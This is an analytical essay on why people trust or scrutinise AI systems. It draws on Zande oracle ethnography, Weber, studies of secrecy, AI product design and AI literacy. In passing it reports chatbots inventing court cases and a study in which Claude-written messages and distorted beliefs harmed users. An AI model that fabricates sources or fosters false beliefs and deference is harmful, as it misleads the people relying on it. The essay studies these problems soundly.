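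Polanyi thought that scientists, too, interpret new evidence through beliefs they already hold. A chemist who gets a seemingly impossible result will suspect a dirty test tube before she doubts the periodic table, and she is nearly always right. Explaining away a single failure is therefore not a sign of magical thinking. The problem with the Zande explanations is that together they could account for any result.

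Political power also protected the oracle. *Spiders In and Out of Court* quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that the oracle's authority in legal disputes had formerly been the king's, which would in itself discourage a serious challenge. This cannot be the whole explanation, though. By the late 1920s the colonial courts no longer accepted the oracle's verdicts as proof of murder or adultery, but the Azande kept consulting it about their health and families.

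Evans-Pritchard may have made Zande thought seem tidier than it was. Geschiere contrasts the orderly system of explanation in Evans-Pritchard's book with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. Diviners elsewhere also respond to contradictions differently. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* reports that diviners among the Mambila, another African people, take a contradictory answer as a reason to explore new possibilities.

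### Blaming the prompt

A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer can readily blame the wording of their request, an explanation that resembles the Zande ones. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot has invented a case might think, "I should have told it to cite only real cases." That explanation gives the lawyer a reason to write a better prompt next time, but not to trust the chatbot less.

Such excuses can have a large effect on how reliable a system seems. Suppose a user sees a chatbot answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and then get 10 of the next 20 wrong. If the user counts every answer, the success rate falls from 90% to 83% (100 out of 120). But if the user blames the ten new errors on bad prompts and leaves them out, the rate appears to rise to 91% (100 out of 110).

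An important difference from the Azande case is that the wording of a prompt affects what a model writes, whereas speaking to a poison presumably has no effect on it. A user who blames the prompt is therefore sometimes right, which makes it harder to recognize when blaming the prompt is only an excuse.

Users scrutinize an AI system when they test the explanation, for example by rewording a question and checking the new answer against another source. If they just keep rewording the question until the answer sounds right, they have only found an answer they like. Asking the same question twice, as the Azande did, can expose a model that is guessing at random, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

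The parallel with the Azande cannot show how often people reason like this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In about 50 cases, people had sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it. Some blamed Claude ("you made me do stupid things"), while others blamed themselves for relying on it ("I should have listened to my own intuition"). Neither remark is about the wording of a prompt. But these people were unhappy about a personal message, so they may not be typical of users who catch the model in a factual error.

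### People who treat Claude as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as an authority over them that offers superior or definitive guidance. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a small model to filter out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest for several features, including this one. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time of the study, published the approximate frequencies.

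| Level | Example of what a user might write | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 conversations |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

Together these come to about 0.6% of conversations, nearly all of them mild. The severe level accounts for roughly 380 of the 1.5 million conversations, which is oddly more than the moderate level. Perhaps users who express this kind of deference tend to do so dramatically, or the rating model assigned the highest level whenever a word like "Master" appeared.

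Another reason to treat the numbers as rough is that the test of the model's ratings was not very demanding. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating in all but the severe cases.

They also sorted 539 of the flagged conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. The classifier had flagged the second-largest group by mistake, since in those conversations the user gave the orders and Claude played the servant. In the next groups, in descending order, users treated Claude as an owner or master, a spiritual or divine figure, and a parent or partner. Some of the "Master" conversations were role-play, and others were about programming, with comments such as "Problem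 solved, my master" in the code. The table must therefore overstate how many users sincerely submitted to Claude.

However, the method can detect only deference that people put into words, so it would miss someone who silently copies every answer into a report. The low figures mean that few people talk to Claude as a follower talks to a prophet, but many people may still accept what it writes.

Sharma and colleagues rated whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or lead the user to act against their values. These risks were more common where authority projection was stronger. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were also more common where authority projection was stronger. Of the four factors studied, authority projection and emotional attachment to Claude were more strongly linked with actual harm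 than dependence and vulnerability were.

The correlation doesn't show that treating Claude as an authority caused the harm, because a person in a crisis may both defer more and make worse decisions. The categories also overlap. A user who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" is both handing over moral judgment and treating Claude as an authority. Since the same model rated both authority and harm from the same text, some of the correlation probably comes from the method.

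The study has some evidence about whether users challenged Claude's answers, though it did not directly measure whether they checked them. Users seldom tested the beliefs against reality in the roughly 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, and they rarely pushed back in the roughly 7,900 with a similar level of risk to moral judgment. These figures cover all the conversations with such risks, including those in which the user did not treat Claude as an authority. Users might also have checked answers with a friend or a search engine without mentioning it.

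The study also suggests that belief in the system survives when its failures are hard to recognise. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them went on believing, and they rated their conversations more favourably than average. Users who had sent a message they regretted gave lower ratings than average. A bad message soon produces an angry reply or a breakup, so the failure is hard to miss, but someone who believes in a conspiracy can interpret almost anything as further proof of it, much as the Azande could with witchcraft. The method partly explains the difference in ratings, however, because the researchers often identified the users who regretted a message by their expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings.

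### Charisma or ordinary trust in expertise

One objection is that trusting a system with a good record is ordinary. People reasonably follow their doctor's advice without knowing much biochemistry or checking everything the doctor says. Sharma and colleagues agree that treating medical professionals as authorities is common and appropriate. They say deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions at odds with a person's own values. Their results give the objection some support, since even at the moderate and severe levels users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor.

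Weber's definitions also support this. He did not count influence that comes from superior skill as authority. In his sense, people obey when they follow a command because of who gave it, whatever they think of its content. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice because they find it convincing is not obeying the chatbot in this sense. "Charisma" therefore fits the user who writes "I submit" much better than it fits the typical user, who has found the system useful.

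A chatbot's good record does not show whether a person trusts it as an expert or as a charismatic leader, because charismatic leaders also need successes. The breadth of the trust is a better clue. Trust in an expert should stay roughly within the field where the expert has done well, so someone who trusts a chatbot's code has little reason to let it decide whether they should divorce. Sharma and colleagues describe some users who deferred to Claude on their daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety all at once. But breadth is not conclusive, because Weber allowed that a leader's charisma might be limited to certain functions, and a general-purpose chatbot may be good at many things.

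The most informative observation would be how people respond to errors they cannot excuse. Researchers could give participants a system with a good record in one subject and then have it make several clear mistakes. Half the participants would write their own prompts, and the other half would use the researchers' prompts, so that they could not blame their own wording. Everyone would then have free access to an answer key and earn money for correct answers, which should persuade people who are merely lazy to check the key.

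If participants trust the system as they would an expert, both groups should open the key more often after the mistakes. If blaming the prompt protects the system's reputation, participants who wrote their own prompts should open it less often than the others. If a participant saw mistakes that had no excuse and still refused a free check with money at stake, it would be hard to say they were relying on the system's record. Researchers could then ask whether checking had felt unnecessary or disloyal, since a sense of disloyalty would be close to the duty felt by the followers Weber described.

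## What AI makers hide and how they present it

Weber's prophets needed signs to prove their powers and had some control over which signs their followers saw. AI companies have similar control because they decide who may use a model, how much to publish about its training, and how it looks on the screen. Sociologists have long argued that people can raise their standing by holding things back, and a few experiments support part of this.

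### Why secrets seem valuable

Georg Simmel, from whom Gell took the link between value and difficulty, argues in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906) that people often guard valuable things, so they tend to assume that anything guarded is valuable. He considers this mistake typical but points out that it is bad logic, since a locked drawer may hold jewellery or old receipts. He thinks timidity and a habit of idealising the unknown make the mistake worse, so that a hidden thing gets more attention than it would if everyone could see it.

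People can gain an advantage over others by claiming to have a secret, even when they have none. Simmel's example is a child who puts other children at a disadvantage by boasting, "I know something that you don't know."

Extra attention can also lead to prying. Governments in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries anxiously hid the size of their debts and armies. According to Simmel, ambassadors responded by getting hold of letters and persuading servants to talk. His theory therefore predicts that people will overrate what is hidden and that some will work hard to uncover it, so secrecy can increase scrutiny as well as reduce it.

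Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) comes closer to a claim about scrutiny. Goffman treats social life as theatre, in which people perform for one another and control what their audience sees. In a passage on "mystification", he reports a widely held notion that performers can create awe by keeping their distance. He relies mainly on an earlier American sociologist, Charles Cooley, who thought that followers idealise a leader they rarely meet. Cooley believed this was partly why people in authority surround themselves with ceremony, especially when they have personal weaknesses to hide. He wrote that the formality of armies and navies helps give officers an "unscrutinized ascendancy" over their men.

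Goffman argues that an audience helps a performer keep secrets. People hold back out of respect, and what they leave unexamined is likely to be what the performer would be ashamed of. If he is right, awe discourages people from checking where they would find the most. He adds that often "the real secret behind the mystery is that there really is no mystery", as many folk tales and initiation rites show.

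Goffman's remark applies to only one of Burrell's sources of opacity, deliberate secrecy. A company that won't describe its training data may be concealing something quite ordinary, such as a large collection of copied web pages. But nobody at the company can fully explain why its model gave a particular answer, so in that case the company has no ordinary explanation to hide.

Goffman doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He says the awe theory may or may not be correct, and his preface admits that his illustrations range from respectable research to colourful memoirs. In one of them, King Haakon of Norway wanted to win over republicans by riding on trams. Frederick Ponsonby, a British courtier, told him this would be a great mistake, because people wanted a king as nebulous as the Delphic oracle. But Haakon's son, Olav V, later took a public train to go skiing during the 1973 oil crisis,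 and Norwegians remember him fondly for it.

Solmaz (2024), in *Gizemlileştirme ve İktidarın Ayrılmazlığı*, a Turkish review of Goffman's theory, goes further than Goffman and argues that mystery and power are inseparable, so that power disappears as mystery decreases. Simmel's history counts against this. He notes that nineteenth-century governments began to publish figures they had once hidden, and that officials by then had enough security and dignity to work in public. Authority can apparently survive openness if people accept it for reasons other than mystery.

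### Experiments with secret documents

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested Simmel's "typical error" directly with three experiments on American foreign policy. The heuristic is the rule of thumb that secret information is good information. The news article *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), written shortly before the paper came out, gives figures for the first two experiments.

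In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played the part of a State Department adviser. They read one good thing and one bad thing about each of four foreign politicians. One politician, for example, had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support each politician. Some learned that the bad information was classified and the good information public, and others learned the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was. Participants evidently gave more weight to the information they thought was secret.

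In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that took different sides on a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one paper. Students rated the Council's paper 8 out of 11 on average if they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public.

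The third experiment has the most bearing on scrutiny, because participants also judged decisions based on the information. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the researchers' description in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the Council had used it to make decisions. Believing the memo had been secret led participants to rate it as more accurate and useful, and to consider the Council's actions wiser.

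These experiments are good evidence that the label can matter, since the researchers assigned it at random and kept the text the same. But the effects are modest, about half a point on a five-point scale and one point on an eleven-point scale, and the first two samples were small. The first experiment can't show whether the secret label raised the weight people gave an item or the public label lowered it. Participants had nothing to check the documents against, so the experiments measured how good people thought the information was, not whether they checked it.

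The rule of thumb is partly sensible in foreign policy. The intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes in its summary of the paper that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. Similarly, the leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so a person who hears that a model is restricted may be right to think it very capable. But they would be wrong to conclude that any particular answer from it needs less checking.

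Another difference is that participants in the experiments could read the secret itself, whereas a chatbot user reads a public answer from a process that the company keeps private. The closest match would be an employee who receives a report and hears that it came from a model few people are allowed to use. Most chatbot users are not in that position. Simmel's effect requires people to know that somebody is keeping something from them, and many users have probably never wondered whether the company publishes the model's size.

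People also care why somebody is keeping a secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, found that respondents generally disliked governments negotiating in secret. They objected less when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and more when the purpose was to avoid criticism at home. This is consistent with Travers and colleagues, since people may disapprove of secrecy and still value the hidden information. The experiment suggests that the public will be more tolerant of an AI company that withholds a model to prevent cyberattacks than of one that hides its training data to avoid lawsuits.

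Complete secrecy would do little for anyone's reputation, because people can't admire something they haven't heard of. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy", in which officials selectively reveal foreign policy secrets, for instance by talking to the press anonymously. It argues that these disclosures can raise public support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. AI companies do something comparable when they publish a model's impressive results but don't release the model.

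### Two restricted releases

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company published samples of the program's writing in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) but released only a much smaller version, saying it was worried that people would use the full one to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

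Some researchers thought the warning was mainly good publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, in the blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), found the decision puzzling because many other researchers were using similar methods. Later events gave the critics some support. In August 2019, two young researchers from Brown University released a version of the full model they had built themselves, before OpenAI released the original. When OpenAI released its model, it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

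OpenAI also had some evidence for its fears. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The model could do roughly what OpenAI had feared, but few people seem to have used it that way. The delay may have helped prevent misuse, but probably not after August, when anyone could download the copy.

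According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

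The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the general case for reading such warnings as advertising in *The AI Con* (2025), written before Mythos. They argue that people who predict catastrophe from AI and people who promise miracles both assume it is enormously powerful, an assumption that suits the companies selling it. Travers and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because they show that labelling something as restricted can by itself make it seem better. The name "Mythos", Greek for "story" or "myth", may also encourage awe.

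Anthropic argues that some of the model's abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, and there is solid evidence that the abilities are real. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers, who had no reason to help Anthropic advertise, withdrew it the next day (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, PostQuantum.com, 2026). The attack did no harm because nobody was using HAWK yet, but the same skill could do serious harm to a system in use.

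Anthropic sells the same model to the public under another name, Fable, which also counts somewhat against the view that withholding it was advertising. A company trying to create mystique by withholding a model would be unlikely to do this. Fable's users can judge for themselves how capable it is at most tasks, which GPT-2's early audience could not do. But customers may find Fable more exciting because they know it is the restricted version of something dangerous.

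Both readings can be right, because a warning can be true and also good for business. When a pharmacy keeps a strong painkiller behind the counter, customers conclude that it must work. The misuse reading is stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2, because the evidence that Mythos is dangerous is much better than the evidence OpenAI had about GPT-2 in February 2019.

Even a well-justified restriction on access reduces scrutiny, because it limits who can check claims about the system. An outside researcher who doubts a claim about Mythos must apply for access or trust those who have it. This loss of scrutiny doesn't depend on awe, and would occur even if everyone were suspicious of the company.

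### How much companies disclose

Companies also withhold information about models that anyone can use. The best overall measure of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compiled since 2023. It scores each developer by how many of 100 specific pieces of information it discloses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), presents the latest edition, which dates from December 2025 and covers 13 companies.

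The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, names training data and computing power among the subjects on which companies are most secretive.

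The average score fell partly because the test got harder. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and demanded more detail for some of them. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a large drop even for a stricter test.

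The five companies that released their models' weights scored better on average than the other eight, but two of them still scored poorly, DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26. A researcher can examine every weight in their models but will struggle to find out what went into the training.

In the index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers or to both. This loosely fits the idea that secrecy reliably brings prestige, in which case companies should be most secretive where prestige matters most. But business customers can also refuse to buy until they see the documents, and they often have lawyers who insist on it. This explanation seems at least as likely, and it implies that buyers get more information when they ask for it.

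The index measures what companies publish, not whether anyone reads it. A chatbot user deciding whether to trust an answer about a medicine would gain little from learning how much electricity it took to train the model. Such disclosures matter more to researchers and regulators, who can't trust a model's test score, for example, without knowing whether the answers were in the model's training data.

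### Sparkles, wands and vague promises

Most people learn what an AI product is supposed to do from its buttons and slogans. *Imposing AI*, by Anaëlle Beignon, Thomas Thibault and Nolwenn Maudet, examines how companies add AI features to familiar software. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of such changes in 53 programs, including products by Google, Microsoft and Adobe. The most common symbol for an AI feature was a spark. The features also tended to be in shades of mauve, often as a gradient, which the researchers associate with magic and things one can't touch.

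Photoshop had a magic wand in 1989, but that tool only selects an area of similar colour. If it selects part of a hat along with the sky, the user can see that it has failed. The spark icon used for AI features can stand for summarising a document, drafting a reply or drawing a picture, and it doesn't indicate which of these the feature does well.

Beignon and colleagues argue that this vagueness protects the product, because people find it hard to criticise the result of an action with no precise goal. A magic trick is supposed to surprise people, so almost any surprising result is acceptable. Suppose one button is labelled "cut this text to 100 words without losing any dates" and another is labelled "add some magic". A user can check the first button's result by counting the words and looking for the dates, but has no similar test for the second.

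Beignon and colleagues use Qwant, a French search engine, as an example of how the metaphor of magic can hide a weakness. Qwant offered an AI-written "flash" answer above its search results, but the answer appeared long after the ordinary results did. They suggest that users who don't know how magic should behave can't tell whether such a delay is normal or whether they did something wrong. This may be too pessimistic, since most users can recognise a slow website however its features are described.

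The magic metaphor can also lower expectations. Beignon and colleagues observe that it prepares people for failed attempts and encourages them to keep adjusting their request until they find the right trick. They say calling AI an assistant has the same effect, because an assistant needs a proper briefing. The user then takes the blame for a bad result, like the lawyer who wishes he had told the chatbot to cite only real cases. But expecting failures may well lead some people to look harder for them.

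Nagy and Neff (2024), in *Conjuring algorithms*, compare the technology industry to a stage magician and apply three principles of stage magic to how OpenAI talked about ChatGPT. Their term "conjuration of algorithms" means the deliberate use of magical storytelling to shape how the public sees a technology. Beignon and colleagues borrow the term but are more cautious about motives, and don't claim that designers intend harm.

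A stage magician differs from Weber's prophet and the Zande oracle because the audience knows there is a method, and many people watch closely to spot it. In the terms used so far, they face opacity without mystery. Even alert viewers miss the trick because the magician directs their attention elsewhere. If Nagy and Neff's comparison holds, the main risk with AI is that people will look at whatever the company shows them, rather than that they will stop looking. For instance, they might marvel at how fluently a chatbot writes and never ask where its figures came from.

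Neither Nagy and Neff nor Beignon and colleagues tested any of this on users. Beignon and colleagues give no percentages because they chose screenshots from programs they and their contacts happened to use. None of the research on secrecy or magic imagery described here measured whether either changes how often people check an AI system's answers, and it isn't clear that anyone has.

A spark icon could instead prompt more scrutiny. It now appears on so many AI features that some people may read it simply as a label meaning "a machine wrote this", and users who know that AI systems make things up would then have a reason to check. A company could test this fairly cheaply by showing half its users a spark and the other half a plain grey icon beside the same answers, then comparing how many in each group opened the sources.

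## Awe, the sense of magic and the wish to use AI

A company that puts a magic wand on a button presumably hopes that people will want a product more if it seems magical. Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) give some support to this idea. People who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it, and the researchers think this is because such people find AI more magical and feel more awe at it. The studies mostly measured receptivity, so they are more relevant to people's willingness to use AI than to their willingness to scrutinize it.

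Most people expect the opposite result. Tully and colleagues polled four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

### Seven studies of knowledge and willingness

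Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy, meaning what people actually know about AI, with multiple-choice tests. Earlier researchers often asked people how much they thought they knew about technology. One test has 25 questions about topics such as where companies use algorithms, how algorithms work and what the law requires. The other has 17 questions, which the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote to match a published list of 17 AI literacy skills. To compare countries in Study 1, the researchers used an existing index of AI talent.

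| Study | Who took part | What counted as receptivity | Change in receptivity with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of adults agreeing with four statements about AI | About 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's talent score |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 per correct answer |
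| 3 | 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1 to 5) | −0.09 per correct answer |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 per correct answer |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1 to 7) | −0.04 per correct answer |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 per correct answer |
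| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person on ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 per correct answer for tasks thought to need human qualities, +0.08 for other tasks |

The strength of the link varied a lot between studies. Literacy accounted for about 10% of the differences in receptivity between people in Study 4, but only about 0.5% in Study 5. In Study 4, someone who answered 18 of the 25 questions correctly would on average score one point lower on the seven-point scale than someone who answered 8 correctly.

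Study 1 is the weakest evidence about individuals. Its measure of receptivity came from an Ipsos survey run in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The average share of people who agreed with its four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier, ranged from 37% to 80% across countries. Richer and better-educated countries tend to have more AI talent, and when Tully and colleagues adjusted for income, education and life expectancy, the drop in receptivity for each doubling of the talent score shrank from about 6 points to under 4. The talent index reflects things like AI job titles and programming activity, so it mostly describes specialists, and a country can have many programmers even if its public knows little about AI.

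### How magic might lead to use

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. AI now does things that people thought required human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour. Someone who knows that a model finds patterns in data can see how it might predict which jokes people will laugh at without finding anything funny. Someone who doesn't know this may suppose that the program has a sense of humour, and its performance then seems magical. The person feels awe, which makes them want to use AI.

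This is close to Gell's account of the matchstick cathedral, with low AI literacy making the method harder to work out. His theory also implies that people who have tried a task themselves feel the most awe, but none of the seven studies tested this. A study could do so by comparing how poets and other people react to AI poetry.

In Study 4, participants rated their agreement with seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and "Artificial intelligence has an air of mystique". People who scored lower on the literacy test agreed more. The scale doesn't quite measure mystery, because none of the statements is about whether anyone could explain AI or whether people ought to try. A well-informed critic might also agree that AI seems to "conjure answers out of thin air", because chatbots can invent court cases.

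Tully and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between literacy and receptivity perceived magic explains. They multiplied the drop in perceived magic with each extra correct answer, which was 0.09 points in Study 4, by the rise in receptivity with each extra point of perceived magic among people with equal literacy. The product had a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to −0.01. The whole link in that study was −0.10, so perceived magic accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of it.

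Study 5 also measured awe, the emotion people feel before something so vast that it does not fit what they already understand. Participants thought about AI in products and services and rated statements such as "I experience feelings of awe" and "I have goosebumps and gasp". Each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated with ratings 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe. The path from literacy to receptivity through magic and then awe had an interval from −0.05 to −0.02, while the total link between literacy and receptivity was −0.04. In this study, magic and awe together could therefore account for at least half of the link and perhaps all of it, though the link was tiny.

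These are correlations between questionnaire answers. Tully and colleagues measured people's literacy, sense of magic and awe but did not change them, and they acknowledge that it is hard to raise anyone's literacy much in a short experiment. The causal order might be different. For instance, people who already enjoy using AI might be more inclined to call it magical.

Study 7 came closer to a causal test because the researchers varied the tasks. They drew up ten pairs of tasks, each from a single field, in which one task seemed to need human qualities and the other did not. In news reporting, for example, the first task was writing an opinionated editorial and the second was checking facts and verifying sources. Each participant saw only one kind of task. Among participants who saw the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, answering six more questions correctly went with a preference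 for AI that was about 0.7 points lower on average. Among those who saw the other tasks, it went with a preference about 0.5 points higher.

The reversal fits the theory well. People should not find it magical when a computer does a task that looks like ordinary computing, and those who know more about AI may prefer to use it for such a task because they think it does the task well. But Tully and colleagues inferred the role of magic from the kind of task and did not report how magical the participants in Study 7 found AI.

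Careless answering could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the literacy test and average about 4 on a seven-point preference scale. If attentive people average 3 for writing an editorial and 5 for checking sources, the random clicker will look unusually keen on AI for the first task and unusually reluctant for the second. To guard against this, Tully and colleagues used screening questions in most of the studies, and in Study 6 they dropped people who admitted to answering at random. In Study 3, the link remained after they adjusted for general knowledge, on which careless people should also score badly. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it may have made some of the links look stronger than they are.

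### Wanting AI without trusting it

People who find AI magical do not necessarily think highly of its abilities. In Study 5, less literate people thought AI less capable of tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane, and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. In follow-up surveys about the tasks in Study 6, less literate people considered using AI for those tasks less ethical and did not think AI more capable of doing them. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for perceived capability and fear in Study 5, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger, which suggests that these doubts had been reducing receptivity.

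Receptivity in these studies is therefore not the same as trust. People can feel drawn to something without having much confidence in it, as when they read horoscopes for fun. The two overlap a little in Studies 1 and 5, where one of the four statements was about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. The capability ratings may be out of date, because Tully and colleagues submitted the article in May 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

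These findings leave it open whether less literate people check AI more or less than others. They might check less because they are enchanted, or more because they doubt its abilities and fear it. Only Study 2 touches on the question. Students saw a one-page report that ChatGPT had written and chose how they would use such a program for four assignments of their own:

1. They would not use it.
2. They would take ideas from it but write the assignment themselves.
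3. They would have it write a first draft and then rewrite the draft.
4. They would have it write the whole assignment and correct any factual errors.
5. They would submit what it wrote without changes.

The last two options differ in whether the student checks the work. Less literate students scored higher on average, but the average doesn't show how many chose to submit the work unchecked. Moving from option 1 to option 2 would also raise a student's score, and that has nothing to do with accepting errors. Two of the assignments, a poem about falling in love in Venice and a story about adolescence, also contain few facts to check. The report on how the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War would be a better test. Among students who chose option 4 or 5 for that report, researchers could see whether the less literate ones chose option 5 more often.

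### Which tools people had tried

Study 3 comes closest to measuring what people do, since participants reported which AI tools they had used over the previous six months. Tully and colleagues averaged the answers for image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) found the same overall link in Tully and colleagues' data but then examined writing assistants separately from the other four kinds of tool.

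The link was much weaker for writing assistants. Inouzhe Valdes's main model adjusts for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. Literacy did not significantly predict how often people used writing assistants (*p* = .387), but it strongly predicted whether they had tried the other tools (odds ratio 0.68). People one standard deviation higher in literacy, or a little over two correct answers, had 32% lower odds of having tried a given tool. If 30% of people with average literacy had tried it, about 23% of those one standard deviation above them would have.

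The result for writing assistants depends on the controls. When Inouzhe Valdes used those from the original article, people with lower AI literacy used writing assistants significantly more often (*p* = .010). The most likely reason is that the original controls include technology readiness, a measure of how inclined a person is to adopt new technology in general. In Study 3, people who knew more about AI scored higher on readiness, and people with higher readiness used more AI. Without a control for readiness, this could partly hide a tendency for people who know more about AI to use it less.

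The main model is better for testing whether less literate people use chatbots more, while the original controls are better for testing whether they use chatbots more than more literate people who are equally keen on technology. Inouzhe Valdes concludes only that literacy has a larger and more stable link with use of the other tools than with use of writing assistants, not that it makes no difference to the use of writing assistants.

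Careless answers might also contribute to this difference. For each of the other four kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of participants said they had never used it, so someone who clicked at random would probably appear to use these tools more than most participants did. Answers about writing assistants were spread more evenly across the scale, so random clicking would distort them less.

Scrutiny matters most for writing assistants because their errors are written fluently, but Study 3 gives Tully and colleagues' account the least support for this kind of tool.

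### Awe and weak arguments

Even if awe makes people want to use AI, it need not make them less critical of what AI tells them. Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, found that awe made students less easily persuaded by weak arguments. In their first experiment, 398 students wrote about a personal memory. To induce awe, the researchers asked some to recall first seeing a panoramic view, such as the Grand Canyon. Others recalled doing the laundry. The students then read nine arguments for a new compulsory exam at their university. Some read strong arguments, such as that graduates' salaries had risen faster at a university with the exam. Others read weak ones, including an informal poll that a professor's son had taken among his friends.

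The weak arguments persuaded the awed students less than they persuaded the students who had written about laundry (*p* = .034), while the strong arguments persuaded both groups about equally. This is better evidence of critical thinking than a general drop in persuasion would be, because students who had simply become suspicious would have resisted the strong arguments too. Amusement made the weak arguments more persuasive.

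The second experiment added an expert source. Its 337 students read a short story, then a deliberately weak essay in favour of harsher grading, supposedly by a distinguished Harvard professor. Students whose story was meant to evoke awe, ending with a view of Paris from the top of the Eiffel Tower, again had relatively negative attitudes to the proposal. If awe made people defer to experts in general, these students should have liked the proposal more.

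The evidence is fairly thin. The first experiment had only about 28 students for each combination of emotion and argument strength, and its result for awe was not far below the usual threshold for significance. *Persuasion Processing* (Parmley, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a conference abstract, reports that weak arguments swayed serene people more than awed people. That is consistent with Griskevicius and colleagues' result, but the difference may have arisen because serenity made people easier to persuade, rather than because awe made them harder to persuade.

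Such stories also may not reliably produce awe. Griskevicius and colleagues tested theirs on a separate group, whose ratings of awe averaged 4.8 out of 6, compared with 0.9 for a story about laundry. But in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* (Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues, 2026), 263 people online read either a similar story about climbing the Eiffel Tower or one about an ordinary tower, and the two groups did not differ significantly in awe.

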